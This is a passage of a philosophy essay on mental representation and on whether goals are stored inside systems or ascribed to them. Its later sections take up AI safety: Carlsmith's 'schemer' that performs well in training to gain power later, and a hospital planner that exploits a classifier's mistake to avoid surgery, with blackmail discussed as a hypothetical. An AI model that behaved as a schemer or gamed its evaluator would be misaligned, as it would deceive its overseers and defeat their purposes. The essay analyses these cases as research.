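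Several critics reply that connectionist networks contain structural representations too. Morgan reports that Garzón and Rodríguez point to networks that learn to sort things into categories. After training, similar things produce similar patterns of activity in the network's middle layer, so the distances between the patterns mirror the similarities between the things. Oron Shagrir's example is a model of how the brain keeps track of where the eyes are pointing. There, a network's activity can settle at any point along a line, and its place on the line corresponds to eye position. Ramsey allows that a few such theories appeal to structure, but Morgan thinks they are about as central to neuroscience as any other theories.

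These examples refute the claim that only classical theories can include inner models. They are weaker evidence that a given network uses its structure. Measuring distances between patterns of activity shows that the structure is there, but experiments on the network are needed to show whether later steps depend on it. If they do not, the structure does not explain the network's success, just as the toy car's colour does not explain how it gets round the bend.

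### In defence of receptors

Even if Ramsey is right about the firing pin, it follows only that reliably responding to something isn't enough to represent it. A receptor might still be a representation because of what else it does. Morgan's example is a set of temperature-sensitive nerve cells that let the fruit fly avoid extreme heat. The fly uses them to stay cool, as the gardener uses the tree, but the cells may also inform the fly about where the heat is, just as a weather report informs someone who reads it only to decide whether to take an umbrella.

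Sprevak argues similarly about the cells that respond to edges. Neuroscientists usually take such a cell to contribute to a larger model of the scene, rather than to be an isolated detector, and they explain a person's success in dealing with objects partly by the accuracy of that model. Ramsey accepts this kind of explanation when a classical theorist gives it, so Sprevak sees no reason to reject it here. If Sprevak is right, the edge cell differs from the firing pin in its later effects. The pin has only one, while the rest of the visual system can combine the cell's activity with that of many other cells.

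In 1988, Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski described a network they had trained to work out the shape of an object from its shading. Some of its units came to respond much like the supposed edge and line detectors in the visual cortex. But when Lehky and Sejnowski examined what those units did in the network, the units appeared to extract information about the curvature of surfaces, not to detect edges. Their responses alone would have suggested the wrong job. This supports Ramsey's view that responding to something is not enough to represent it, but it also supports his critics, who say that he dismisses receptors without looking at the whole system around them.

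Robert Rupert denies that internal representations must resemble ordinary ones. According to Ward, he holds that representation is a theoretical posit that need not match our everyday notion, and that detectors are genuine mental representations when they are part of a cognitive system. Physicists did not have to keep to the everyday meaning of "force" either. But the word then supports fewer of the conclusions that made it interesting. Akagi, in *Representation Re-construed*, tries to save the receptor notion by restricting it to things we construe as organisms. This excludes taps and guns, but it doesn't explain what representation contributes to our understanding of the organisms.

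Ward also counts Rosa Cao among those who think Ramsey dismisses receptors too quickly. In a Transmitter discussion (2025) with Krakauer, Frances Egan and others, Cao was willing to let scientists keep the word "representation" for things that have little to do with mental representation, but she objected to "equivocating between the two" and pretending to have an explanation. Her position is more modest than Rupert's, and it does not answer Ramsey's question about mental representation.

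According to Ramsey, receptors seem to represent because we think of them as being like a dashboard oil light or a pregnancy test. Both devices simply respond to a condition, and we learn something from both, but he says this is only because an intelligent person reads them. Without that person, the light is the last step in a causal process like any other. He thinks that anyone who models a brain state on the oil light is still assuming a reader without acknowledging it.

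### Is a map just a complicated detector?

Morgan's main argument is that there is no difference between receptors and structural representations in the first place. He starts from the psychologist C. R. Gallistel's theory, which he considers the best version of the structural view. Gallistel sets three conditions for a state of the brain to represent something in the world:

1. The relations between the possible states of the brain match relations between the possible states of the thing.
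2. Causal influence from the thing to the brain establishes and maintains this match.
3. The brain uses the match to guide behaviour towards the thing.

Dretske's receptors already meet the conditions about causes and use, and Morgan argues that they also meet the condition about matching relations. The metal strip in a thermostat bends further as the room gets warmer, so the order of its positions matches the order of the temperatures. Even an oil light has two states that correspond to two levels of oil. A strip with ten distinguishable positions preserves the order of 45 pairs of temperatures (10 × 9 / 2), while a light with two states preserves the order of just one pair of oil levels. On Morgan's view, the light discriminates less finely than the strip but is just as much an instrument. Gregory Nirshberg and Lawrence Shapiro likewise argued in 2021 that indicators and structural representations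 differ in degree, not in kind.

This is a persuasive argument that receptors have structure, but it doesn't show that every structural representation is a receptor. Ramsey's own toy car seems to be a counterexample. The groove doesn't respond to the road. If someone straightened the road, the groove would keep its shape and the car would crash. Morgan can say that the groove fails Gallistel's second condition and so isn't a structural representation in Gallistel's sense, but then he has shown only that Gallistel's notion coincides with Dretske's. Ramsey's might still be different.

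Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski argued in 2017 that structural similarity is causally relevant to what a system achieves, and that this distinguishes structural representations from detectors. *Neural Representations Unobserved* (Facchin 2023), which is sceptical about structural representations in the brain, draws on their argument. Other things being equal, changing a map so that it resembles the terrain less makes a traveller more likely to get lost. The similarity is therefore a cause of her success, by the usual experimental standard that one thing causes another if changing the first changes the second. The same test works for the toy car. If we filed down one bend of the groove, the car should fail at the corresponding bend of the road and not before it. An oil light has no comparable structure to alter. Swapping its two states would destroy the match, but it would also make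 the light come on at the wrong times, so we could explain the resulting failures as failures of detection.

Gładziejewski had also proposed a stricter definition than Gallistel's. As Facchin sets it out, the vehicle must be similar in structure to its target, and the similarity must guide the system's actions. The similarity must also be able to guide them when the vehicle is decoupled from the target, as when someone plans a walk at home with a map. The system must also be able to detect errors, as a walker does when the map keeps leading her astray. The toy car probably fails this last condition, because nothing in it registers that the groove is wrong.

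Facchin (2021) argued that some receptors meet even these conditions, so that if receptors fail the job description challenge, as Ramsey says, structural representations fail it too. A defender of receptors could accept this link but conclude that both pass. The argument is therefore a problem only for those who, like Ramsey, want to accept structural representations and reject receptors.

His 2023 paper raises a different problem, which is whether there are any structural representations in the brain. He looks for them in the responses of single neurons, in the maps that areas of the brain form, and in the patterns of activity of whole populations, and finds none. His standard is that each part of the vehicle must correspond to exactly one part of the target, and that a single relation between the vehicle's parts must match a single relation between the target's:

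if vₐ R v_b, then tₐ R* t_b

Here vₐ and v_b are parts of the vehicle, and tₐ and t_b are the parts of the target that correspond to them. On a map, R could be "is to the left of" and R* "is to the west of". A map would break the rule if one dot stood for both Paris and Rome, or if it showed some distances by spacing and others by the colour of the dots. Facchin calls this a liberal standard, but the demand for one-to-one correspondence may still be too strict. A traveller can use a small map that shows two neighbouring villages as one dot to reach either village. Morgan avoids the demand by allowing several parts of the world to correspond to one part of the model.

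Another question is what a system gains from structure. Artiga and Martínez (2025), in *Editors' introduction*, describe Mann's result that the arrangement of a set of vehicles can carry information that the vehicles alone do not, but that a different set with no such arrangement can always carry the same amount. Mann suggests that structure may matter because it makes some problems feasible to solve. For example, a table of the distances between 100 towns needs 4,950 entries, while a map needs only 100 dots. The table gives a traveller no less information about distances, but it's much harder to compile and keep correct. If that is the advantage of maps, it comes in degrees, as Nirshberg and Shapiro say, and it need not mark where representation begins.

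Morgan does not think meeting Gallistel's conditions makes a state mental. Plants have internal clocks that keep time with day and night and control activities that must happen at the right hour. These clocks meet the conditions, and Ramsey told Morgan they might count as structural representations. Psychologists originally wanted to explain how people remember, imagine and plan for things that are not in front of them. Morgan thinks this takes a richer notion of representation than either the receptor or the structural notion, and he expects research on neural networks to help supply it.

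### What counts as evidence in the brain

Neuroscientists have meanwhile gone on reporting that groups of neurons represent faces, places and directions of movement. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, try to set out systematically what evidence they offer for such claims. Suppose we suspect that a neural response r represents how ripe an apple is, which we call s. The framework distinguishes four things that an experiment can show. Three of them concern the relation between r and the apple, and Pohl and colleagues define them with Shannon's measures of information. H(s) is our uncertainty about s, and I(s; r) is how much of it we lose by learning r:

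sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)
specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)
invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

Here n is some other feature, such as the colour of the packaging, and the vertical bar means "given that we already know". Suppose half the apples are ripe and the response has four equally common levels. Levels 1 and 2 occur only with unripe apples, and levels 3 and 4 only with ripe ones. Learning the level removes all doubt about ripeness, so I(s; r) and H(s) are both 1 bit and sensitivity is 1. But H(r) is 2 bits, so specificity is only 0.5. If random noise determines whether an unripe apple produces level 1 or 2 and whether a ripe one produces level 3 or 4, the response is fully invariant to packaging. If half the apples come in red packaging and half in green, and the colour determines which of the two levels occurs, invariance is 0.

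The remaining dimension is functionality, which requires the brain to use the information. Activity might spill over into a neighbouring area and carry information about ripeness there without affecting what the person does. Pohl and colleagues therefore value experiments that change the neural activity directly. In 1990, Salzman, Britten and Newsome stimulated neurons in monkeys' visual cortex that respond most to a certain direction of motion. The monkeys then became more likely to report motion in that direction. Damage to the same area impairs the perception of motion, which also suggests that the monkeys use the information there.

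In *Mental Representation Without Neural Representation*, the neuroscientist John Krakauer and Ramsey reply that what scientists commonly offer as evidence for neural representations is not evidence for them. According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary in *Intro to the Symposium*, Krakauer and Ramsey argue that Pohl and colleagues overstate what we gain by positing neural representations, because we can explain and predict just as much by treating the neurons as "causal mediators", which pass on effects without representing anything. Krakauer and Ramsey want a higher standard of evidence, which would depend, for example, on how higher-level computations consume a neural state.

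Morgan's tap shows why they have a case. Suppose its sensor never makes a mistake. We can then tell from its state whether there are hands under the tap, so its sensitivity is 1. Nothing else makes its state vary, so its specificity is also 1. It responds to hands of any size or colour. An electrician who sends a current through its wire will turn on the water, just as Salzman and his colleagues changed the monkeys' reports. If high scores and a successful intervention were enough, the sensor would be an excellent representation of hands.

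Pohl and colleagues have a partial answer to this in their paper. They present the four dimensions as a way to sort the evidence neuroscientists already use, and they do not claim that a high score on all four defines a representation. Their account of functionality also refers to integrating information with other cognitive processes, and a tap has no such processes. They cite a study in which Wilming and colleagues followed a decision through the human brain, from signals in the visual areas, through accumulating evidence and forming a plan, to pressing a button. Each stage changed the information and passed it on, and activity related to the choice also fed back into the visual areas, which makes the system much more complex than a sensor and a valve. But Krakauer and Ramsey can ask why a long chain of mediators with feedback should represent anything if a short one does not.

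Both sides agree that carrying information isn't enough to make something a representation, but they disagree about what sort of use is also required. Krakauer and Ramsey's appeal to consumption brings them close to Millikan, although her consumers can be as simple as the mechanism that moves a frog's tongue. Krakauer and Ramsey still need a definition of higher-level consumption that does not presuppose representation. The family tree suggests one. The computer follows different links to answer different questions, and we can describe each step mechanically, but we can't explain why the answers are right without saying what the links stand for. An experimenter would have to find something similar downstream of the monkey's motion-sensitive neurons.

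Aizawa, in *Evidence for Representation*, looks for support elsewhere. Scientists often infer that something unobserved exists because it would explain what they have observed. Tolman inferred in 1948 that rats have cognitive maps because such maps would explain how rats find their way through mazes. In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded from the cells now called place cells and took them to represent the rat's position. Aizawa thinks these two kinds of evidence belong together, though he admits that nobody has yet worked out how they combine.

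Krakauer and Ramsey could accept Tolman's inference and still resist the conclusion about the cells. They think cognitive representations are real at higher levels of analysis, and deny only that there is good evidence that neurons and their states represent. The computer shows how this could be true. It stores a family tree, but no single transistor represents Ann, and someone who recorded from one transistor at a time might never find the tree. But the tree must be somewhere in the pattern of charges, or the program could not follow its links. If rats have maps, Krakauer and Ramsey still have to explain how a map can guide the animal when no state of any group of its neurons, however large, represents the maze.

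## The view that goals are ascribed to whole systems

Krakauer and Ramsey think that a rat may have a map although none of its neurons represents the maze. Dennett's view is that something similar could be true of goals. He holds that a system has a goal if we can reliably predict what it does by assuming that it has the goal, along with suitable beliefs and enough sense to act on them. The system may also store the goal in an internal state, but it doesn't have to. If he is right, the homunculus regress need not start, because a system can have a goal without containing a representation of it that something else has to read.

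### A program that wants its queen out

In *Brainstorms*, Dennett recalls hearing the designer of one chess program complain that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because opponents could count on chasing that program's queen around the board. Yet none of the program's many explicit representations meant anything like "get the queen out early".

Dennett doesn't explain where the habit came from, but it could arise in a program that looks a few moves ahead and scores each position partly by how many squares its pieces can reach. The queen can't move at the start of a game, but it can reach 27 squares from the middle of an empty board. Such a program will therefore tend to bring its queen out as soon as a path opens, although its code only counts squares. The habit results from the scoring rule, the looking ahead and the rules of chess together,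 so a programmer couldn't remove it by deleting one line without also changing the rest of the program's play.

Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. He contrasts it with two others. From the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up. From the design stance, we predict that it will do what its maker built it to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. *The Intentional Strategy* (1997) sets out how the intentional stance works. We treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will do what would satisfy those wants if those beliefs were true. We can predict a chess program's moves this way without assuming that it plays perfectly. If we know that it values rooks no more highly than knights, we can predict some of its bad trades.

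This view seems to let us ascribe goals to almost anything. We could say that a lectern wants to stay where it is and believes that standing still will keep it there. Dennett replies that this ascription gains us nothing, since we already knew the lectern would stay there, whereas ascribing goals to people gains us a great deal. He imagines Martians who can predict the motion of every particle in a stockbroker's body. Unless they also see the stockbroker as wanting to buy shares, they will miss the fact that he could have placed the same order with different finger movements. Dennett doesn't regard goals as fictions, because the patterns they pick out are real. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* applies this idea to AI, recommending that we ask how much sense it makes to consider a given system an agent instead of debating whether the systems we build will "be agents".

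Dennett was criticising Jerry Fodor, who held that wanting something is a relation to an inner representation that means that thing, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor accepted the chess example but denied that it undermined his view. He answered that a machine need not store a rule it never consults, but must store the board positions it computes over. This seems right as far as it goes. The example shows that a system can have one goal-like tendency without storing it, but the same program may still store other things, such as the score its moves are meant to raise.

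### Egan's gloss

Frances Egan agrees with Dennett that our purposes help to determine what we say a system represents, but she is a realist about vehicles. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (Heemskerk, 2025) describes her view that a complete explanation of a mental ability has three components: the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the algorithm and structures that compute it, and the environmental conditions with which its states normally vary. Scientists specify what the states are about in a separate "gloss", which connects the theory with the ability they wanted to explain. For example, some brain activity varies with the presence of faces, but also with the presence of face-like shapes and of two dots above a curved line. Egan thinks scientists say it represents faces because they and their readers are interested in how people recognise faces.

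In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan argues that even Shea's theory needs such choices to assign determinate contents. In Shea's toy robot, nothing settles whether the stored number means "power source" or "place worth reaching". On Egan's view, an engineer could pick whichever description suits her purpose, and the subtraction would explain the robot's movements equally well. A system could then contain a real state that steers it, but which goal that state represents would depend partly on us.

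Egan requires that a change in content make a difference to the system itself, and that a natural relation, not the scientist's interests, determine what the content is. Heemskerk accepts these standards but argues that some contents meet them. His example is Chang and Tsao's (2017) study of face recognition. They recorded from face-responsive areas of monkeys' brains and found that each cell's firing rose with a face's position along one axis in a space of facial features. The firing of about 200 cells was enough to reconstruct the face a monkey had seen. Heemskerk argues that the content of such states depends on what they encode and on what the system can decode from them.

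Egan could answer that encoding and decoding already appear in her theory under other names, so calling the result "content" adds nothing. Even if Heemskerk is right, the argument is harder to extend to goals. A cell can encode a face by responding to it, but a goal usually concerns something that hasn't happened yet.

Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object instead to Egan's realism about vehicles. To find a vehicle, neuroscientists look for signals that correlate with something in the experiment, such as a cue, and provisionally treat that as the content. They then revise the vehicle and content together, and may decide that the vehicle is the timing of the spikes rather than their rate, or a whole population of cells rather than a single one. Mace and Roskies conclude that Egan can't include vehicles in the theory but leave out their contents. She could reply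 that how scientists find a mechanism is a separate question from how it works. Mace and Roskies concede that a finished theory might describe the brain in purely causal terms. Their objection is stronger against anyone who hasn't found the vehicle yet, as is usual for someone looking for a goal inside a neural network.

### The goal slot

Writers on AI safety have had their own version of this dispute. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks whether training could produce a schemer, a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. He observes that some analyses treat a model as if it had a "goal slot" cleanly separable from a "goal-achieving engine". On this picture, if training changed what was in the slot, the engine would immediately pursue the new goal just as well as the old one. Carlsmith writes that future models might be like this, but he doubts that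 people are. If a man mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future, a tiny change to the strengths of his synapses would probably not make him devote himself to the distant future instead.

In a later part of the same work, *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, he calls systems that fit the picture clean. In messy systems, behaviour that looks goal-directed emerges from a tangle of local habits, impulses and desires. He suspects that people are somewhere in between. We can work out how to do a task we have never done, which suggests an engine that accepts new goals, but we also grab a cookie as we pass the jar without deciding to.

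One of his examples shows how goals and abilities can be inseparable. Bob, who cares deeply about animals, takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for animal charities. Fred is just as strong and clever, but he loves the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because the compassion that gives Bob his goal also distracts him and makes him handle the animals more gently. Changing Bob's goal would therefore also change how well he works.

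In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reject the goal slot. They use "goal realism" for the view that goals are fundamental and explain why a system behaves as it does. Their own view, goal reductionism, is that talk of goals is a way of sorting patterns of behaviour. On this view, an AI learns many habits, each triggered by particular circumstances, and people may or may not find it convenient to sum these up as a goal. They count Dennett among the philosophers who hold a similar view.

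Belrose and Pope want to rebut a counting argument for expecting schemers. The argument is that training will probably produce a schemer, because a great many goals could lead a model to scheme and only a few would make it behave well for its own sake. They doubt that one can ever infer probabilities from such counts. They also argue that anyone who does so should count only what is most basic in explaining behaviour. If goals are summaries of behaviour, counting them gives no evidence about which behaviour training will produce.

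### What a separable goal costs

Their first argument against goal slots is that the slots are inefficient. Training a whole network for one task usually works better than assembling it from reusable modules. A system that can pursue any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current one, and it can't take the shortcuts that a fixed goal allows.

Suppose a delivery robot works in a building with 50 rooms. If it always delivers to room 7, it needs to store only which door to take next from each of the other 49 rooms. None of those 49 entries refers to room 7. From the intentional stance, the robot wants to get to room 7, but as with the chess program, no state inside it represents that goal. To get from any room to any other in the same way, the robot would need 50 × 49 = 2,450 entries, and it would use at most 49 of them for a delivery to any one room.

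The second robot could instead store the 60 doors, with the two rooms that each one connects, and search this map for a route to whatever room number is in a certain register. The register is then a goal slot. For one destination, the table is smaller than the map, with 49 entries. It already needs 98 entries for two destinations, and as the number grows, the map becomes much smaller than the table, even if we include the search procedure.

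A commenter under the essay makes essentially this point. Networks often have more adjustable weights than training examples, yet they tend to find general patterns rather than only memorise the examples. The commenter thinks general-purpose search may appear for the same reason, since one procedure that accepts many problems is a compressed version of many separate solutions. People also solve a large problem by dividing it into smaller ones and applying the same methods to each, pursuing one subgoal after another. Evolution shaped each organism as a whole, but organisms still have separable parts.

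The same commenter had little confidence that search was a form of compression in the networks of 2024, and admitted that nobody had rigorously defined general-purpose search. One of the essay's authors had asked for such a definition. The delivery robot example suggests that the answer depends on the training tasks. A robot that must go wherever people send it would benefit from developing a goal slot, but one that delivers to only one room would not. Carlsmith similarly writes that varied environments favour explicit reasoning about means and ends, while pressure to act quickly in a narrow range of situations favours local habits.

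### The hospital planner

Belrose and Pope also argue that even if a system contains an explicit objective, that objective need not govern what the system does. They imagine a hospital that plans operations with a computer program. The program uses a language model to generate N plans, uses a classifier to estimate how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and chooses the plan with the lowest estimate. What the system does depends on which plans the language model tends to generate, as well as on the objective of minimising lawsuits.

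Some invented figures make this clearer. Suppose the language model proposes an ordinary operation 90 per cent of the time, and the classifier puts the risk of a lawsuit at 2 per cent. Almost all its other plans add extra safety checks, for an estimated risk of 1 per cent. One plan in 10,000 tells the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. The classifier has learned that thorough cleaning goes with few lawsuits, so it estimates a risk of only 0.1 per cent. If the model proposes a kind of plan with probability p, at least one of N plans will be of that kind with probability

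1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The planner therefore chooses the different kinds of plan with these probabilities:

| N | Ordinary operation | Extra checks | Cleaning, no surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% | 0.1% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
| 100,000 | practically 0 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

The explicit objective is the same in every row. It makes no difference with one plan and makes the hospital more careful with ten. With 100,000, the planner almost always finds the plan to stop all surgery, which exploits the classifier's mistake. Belrose and Pope predict this sort of failure, but they think a larger N would not lead the planner to scheme, for example by blackmailing the administrator into cancelling all surgery. There is no reason to expect a classifier trained on old medical plans to give blackmail an exceptionally low score. If it estimated the risk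 at 2 per cent, the blackmail plan would rank below the cleaning plan however many plans the model proposed.

The example shows that we can't infer a system's behaviour from its explicit objective alone, but the objective does affect that behaviour. Suppose someone replaces the classifier with one that ranks plans by how little time they take to prepare, and ordinary operations take the least. With N = 10, the planner would now choose an ordinary operation practically every time instead of 35 per cent of the time. With N = 1, the replacement would change nothing. We can therefore measure how much the objective affects the planner's choices by replacing it.

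The planner's search is also rather weak, since it can only choose among plans that the language model proposes. A system that built new plans from parts and kept improving the best one would depend less on its initial proposals. But its objective would be no better, and it might just find the classifier's mistakes sooner. The worry about scheming depends on whether the plans that score highest by the inner criterion would achieve something in the world. The essay gives a reason to doubt that they would, but doesn't rule it out.

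### What a realist can keep

Belrose and Pope have in mind the definition of an optimizer that Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". This depends on the algorithm the system runs, not on its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

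Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective that a trained network uses in its search from its behavioural objective, which its behaviour appears to serve. Arguably even a brick has a behavioural objective, because we can always say that it aims to do what it does. They find this uninformative, just as Dennett finds it uninformative to say that a lectern wants to stay where it is.

The contrast matters when behaviour fits two objectives equally well. In one of their examples, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where all the doors are red. Later it enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors. It might head for the doors or for the red objects, and we can't tell which from its behaviour in training. If the agent searches with a stored criterion, a researcher who could read the criterion might predict where it will go. Dennett can reply that the relevant pattern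 includes what the agent would do in new mazes, so there is already a fact about which goal it has. But we can't learn which goal that is until we try a new maze or look inside the agent.

Hubinger and colleagues anticipated part of the difficulty with the hospital planner. In a footnote, they assume that search gives a system coherent objectives, but admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. The planner searches, but what it pursues changes with N, which suggests that search isn't sufficient.

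A realist can also point to the difference between the two delivery robots. An engineer who wants to send the first to room 8 instead of room 7 has to change every entry that would lead it the wrong way. She can redirect the second by changing one number, and copying that number into an identical robot will send it to the same room. Experimenters have similarly redirected some trained networks by changing a few internal states. An internal state that one can remove, copy and exchange with these effects is not just a convenient description of the system's behaviour.

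Belrose and Pope could accept this about the register and still deny that goals are fundamental, since training produced the register because of the behaviour it led to. One of them argues in the comments that common training methods, according to their equations, directly make some actions more likely and others less likely. This is a good reason to expect training to produce rewarded behaviour, but training can do so only by changing whatever inside the network causes that behaviour. The commenter who defended general-purpose search points out that a reductionist could just as well reduce goals to an inner mechanism. One can therefore hold that some goals are real inner causes without holding that they are fundamental.

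Belrose and Pope also argue that the physical world cannot contain goals with precise contents, and cite Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots. But an internal state can steer an animal even if the state's content is vague. Millikan and Neander disagree about what the frog aims at, but both treat its internal signal as a real cause of its snapping.

More recent work has asked whether examining a system's internals is enough to ascribe goals to it. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider large language models' internal representations and their dispositions to act. According to Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Goldstein and Levinstein think it is easier to defend the claim that these models have beliefs and desires by appealing to inner states than by interpreting behaviour,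 because we have complete access to a model's internals but only limited evidence of how it behaves.

Friedman and Duede doubt that complete access to a system's internals is either necessary or sufficient for identifying its goals. They mention a theory on which desiring something involves many dispositions, such as attending to reasons to have it and noticing information that bears on whether one has it. We may have to watch a system in many settings to find out whether it has these dispositions. They make a similar point about belief. A lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it, and the difference appears when the stakes or the evidence change. A simple model that reads "true" or "false" from a network's activity would probably miss this difference. This is a reasonable warning against inferring a desire from one internal state, but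 it doesn't support the stronger view that there is nothing inside to find. Friedman and Duede want to combine tests of behaviour with tools for looking inside.

### Goals that work against each other

The two approaches also differ over whether a system's goals must cohere. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that anyone who ascribes goals on the basis of behaviour assumes that they cohere to some extent. If a system kept undoing its own work, we couldn't make sense of its behaviour by saying what it was trying to do. On a realist view, if each inner state gets its content from its own causes, history or use, nothing prevents a system from storing goals that defeat one another.

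In a summary from April 2026, Shea gives the example of someone at a buffet who wants both to eat and to keep the respect of his friends. He must weigh these goals fairly consistently. If he sacrificed his reputation for food at one moment and food for his reputation at the next, he might end up with neither, however cleverly he pursued each goal while it lasted. Shea concludes that realists must add mechanisms that coordinate a system's goals to their account of agency. He treats this as a matter of degree, and he thinks the need grows as systems become more sophisticated, because they have more ways to undermine their own goals.

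A change to Shea's toy robot shows why the addition is necessary. Suppose an engineer stores two numbers in it, 10 for the power source and 0 for a place where it has to collect parcels. Every second the robot rolls one unit towards one of these positions, alternating between them. If it starts at 5, it moves to 6, then back to 5, and repeats this until its battery runs out. Each number controls the wheels half the time, and the engineer stored each one to bring the robot to a particular place, so a realist can say that it has two goals. Someone who only watched it would more likely say that it wanted to stay near the middle, or that it wanted nothing.

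Now suppose she adds a rule for choosing between the two numbers. When the battery is less than half full, the robot heads for 10 until it has recharged. Otherwise it heads for 0. The stored numbers are the same, but the robot now reaches both places and keeps running. The rule only compares the battery's charge with a fixed value, so the robot can pursue both goals without an inner overseer who understands them. A person's goals conflict in many more ways, and weighing them may take much more than one comparison, but the realist can try to divide that ability into simpler parts too.

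According to a comment under Shea's summary, instrumentalists, who ascribe representations because doing so helps make sense of behaviour, used to argue that representations can't have contents one at a time. This is somewhat plausible for goals. If a rat doesn't approach food, it may not be hungry, or it may be hungry but more afraid of a cat, and we can't tell which without considering its other goals and beliefs. But treating goals as coherent by definition makes it harder to account for incoherent behaviour, and Shea notes that people normally act quite incoherently. A realist can say that a person who alternately diets and binges has two real desires and no stable way of weighing them, while someone who looks for one rational pattern in her behaviour may struggle to say what she wants.

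Realists can therefore attribute stored goals to a system one at a time, but each such claim establishes less than it seems to. Suppose an experimenter finds a state in a network that makes it seek gold coins, and shows that the network stops seeking them when she removes the state. This is evidence that the state produces the coin-seeking, but it doesn't show what the network would give up for gold coins, or whether another state would take over in a different situation. To claim that the whole system is after gold coins, she would also have to test it where its goals conflict, and find that it weighs them in much the same way each time. A claim that a model is scheming needs this kind of evidence even more because, as Carlsmith points out, a schemer must behave well because it calculates that doing so will bring it power, and must be ready to stop behaving well when the time comes.

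## When a stored goal state is more than a trigger

Removing a state from a network can show that the state causes coin-seeking, but not that it is a goal. Cutting the nerve to a muscle also stops the muscle from contracting, and hardly anyone would call the nerve's activity a goal. It looks more like a trigger, a state that reliably causes one behaviour and represents nothing. Anyone who believes in stored goals has to explain what a goal state does besides causing behaviour.

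### A thermostat that stores a 20

Suppose an electronic thermostat stores the number 20, the temperature in degrees Celsius that its owner has chosen. A sensor in the room reads 17. The thermostat subtracts the reading from the stored number, gets an error of 3, and runs an electric heater at 500 watts for each degree of error:

heating = 500 × (20 − 17) = 1,500 watts

If an engineer deletes the subtraction, the 20 stays in memory, but the heater stays off however cold the room gets. If she restores the subtraction, the heater comes on again. The "reader" of this goal is one subtraction, which logic gates can carry out. So a stored goal, like the robot's stored coordinates, has effects only if something downstream uses it, but that thing doesn't have to be intelligent.

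The example leaves open whether the 20 means anything. An engineer could describe the circuit as comparing two voltages and never mention temperature. Even if the 20 is a goal, its effects don't make it obvious which goal. Suppose the room loses 100 watts for each degree it is warmer than the air outside. When it is 2 degrees outside, a room at 17 loses 1,500 watts, which is what the heater supplies, so the room stays at 17 and never reaches 20. Someone who went only by results might say the stored number means "keep the room at 17". The owner would say it means "keep the room at 20" and the heater is too weak to do it.

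The reading of 17 is easier to interpret than the stored goal of 20. Bechtel's *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* quotes a definition by the computer scientist Allen Newell: X designates Y relative to a process P if, when P takes X as input, what P does depends on Y. The reading fits this definition because it makes the result of the subtraction depend on the room's temperature. The stored 20 doesn't depend on anything in the room, and a room at 20 degrees does not yet exist.

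### Watt's governor

In 1995 the philosopher Timothy van Gelder argued that a device can control something without using representations at all. His example was the governor that James Watt added to the steam engine to keep its flywheel turning at a steady speed. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. The faster the spindle turns, the higher the arms swing, and as they rise, a linkage closes the valve that lets in steam. When the engine slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. At a steady speed, the angle θ between each arm and the spindle satisfies

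cos θ = g / (lΩ²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arm and Ω is the speed of the spindle in radians per second. If the arms are 40 centimetres long, the angle is 45 degrees at about 56 turns a minute and 60 degrees at about 67.

Bechtel thinks the angle of the arms on Watt's governor represents the engine's speed, because the valve uses the angle as a stand-in for the speed. The flywheel's speed can't open or close the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn the speed into an angle, which a linkage can use. Van Gelder denied that the angle is a representation, pointing out that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replies that it doesn't matter whether they use the word. Van Gelder also argued that correlating with the speed would not be enough to make the angle a representation. Bechtel agrees, but he thinks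 the valve's use of the angle supplies what is missing.

Van Gelder also denied that the arms' angle correlates with the spindle's speed while the speed is changing. If the spindle speeds up from 56 turns a minute to 67, the arms take time to swing up from 45 degrees to 60, and the valve is already closing as they rise. For Bechtel, this means only that the representation is briefly out of date. Van Gelder's main reason for denying that the angle represents the speed was that the two continuously determine each other, a relationship he considered too subtle to count as representation. Bechtel sees no reason why something can't stand in for a thing that it also helps to control. He seems right, since a speedometer reading still represents a car's speed when it makes the driver slow down and the reading changes as a result.

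Bechtel's appeal to Watt's purpose is less convincing, because Ramsey's firing pin also exists to pass something on in a usable form, yet it doesn't represent anything.

The dispute is about the engine's actual speed, not its desired speed. Van Gelder contrasted Watt's governor with an imaginary computational governor, which measures the speed, compares it with a desired speed, calculates how far to adjust the valve, adjusts it and starts again. The computational governor stores a goal, as the thermostat does. In Watt's governor, the length of the arms and the shape of the linkage help determine the speed at which the engine settles, but no separate state stores that speed for comparison with the actual one. If the engine has a goal, it has one only in Dennett's sense that we can predict its behaviour by assuming one.

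### Ward's answer

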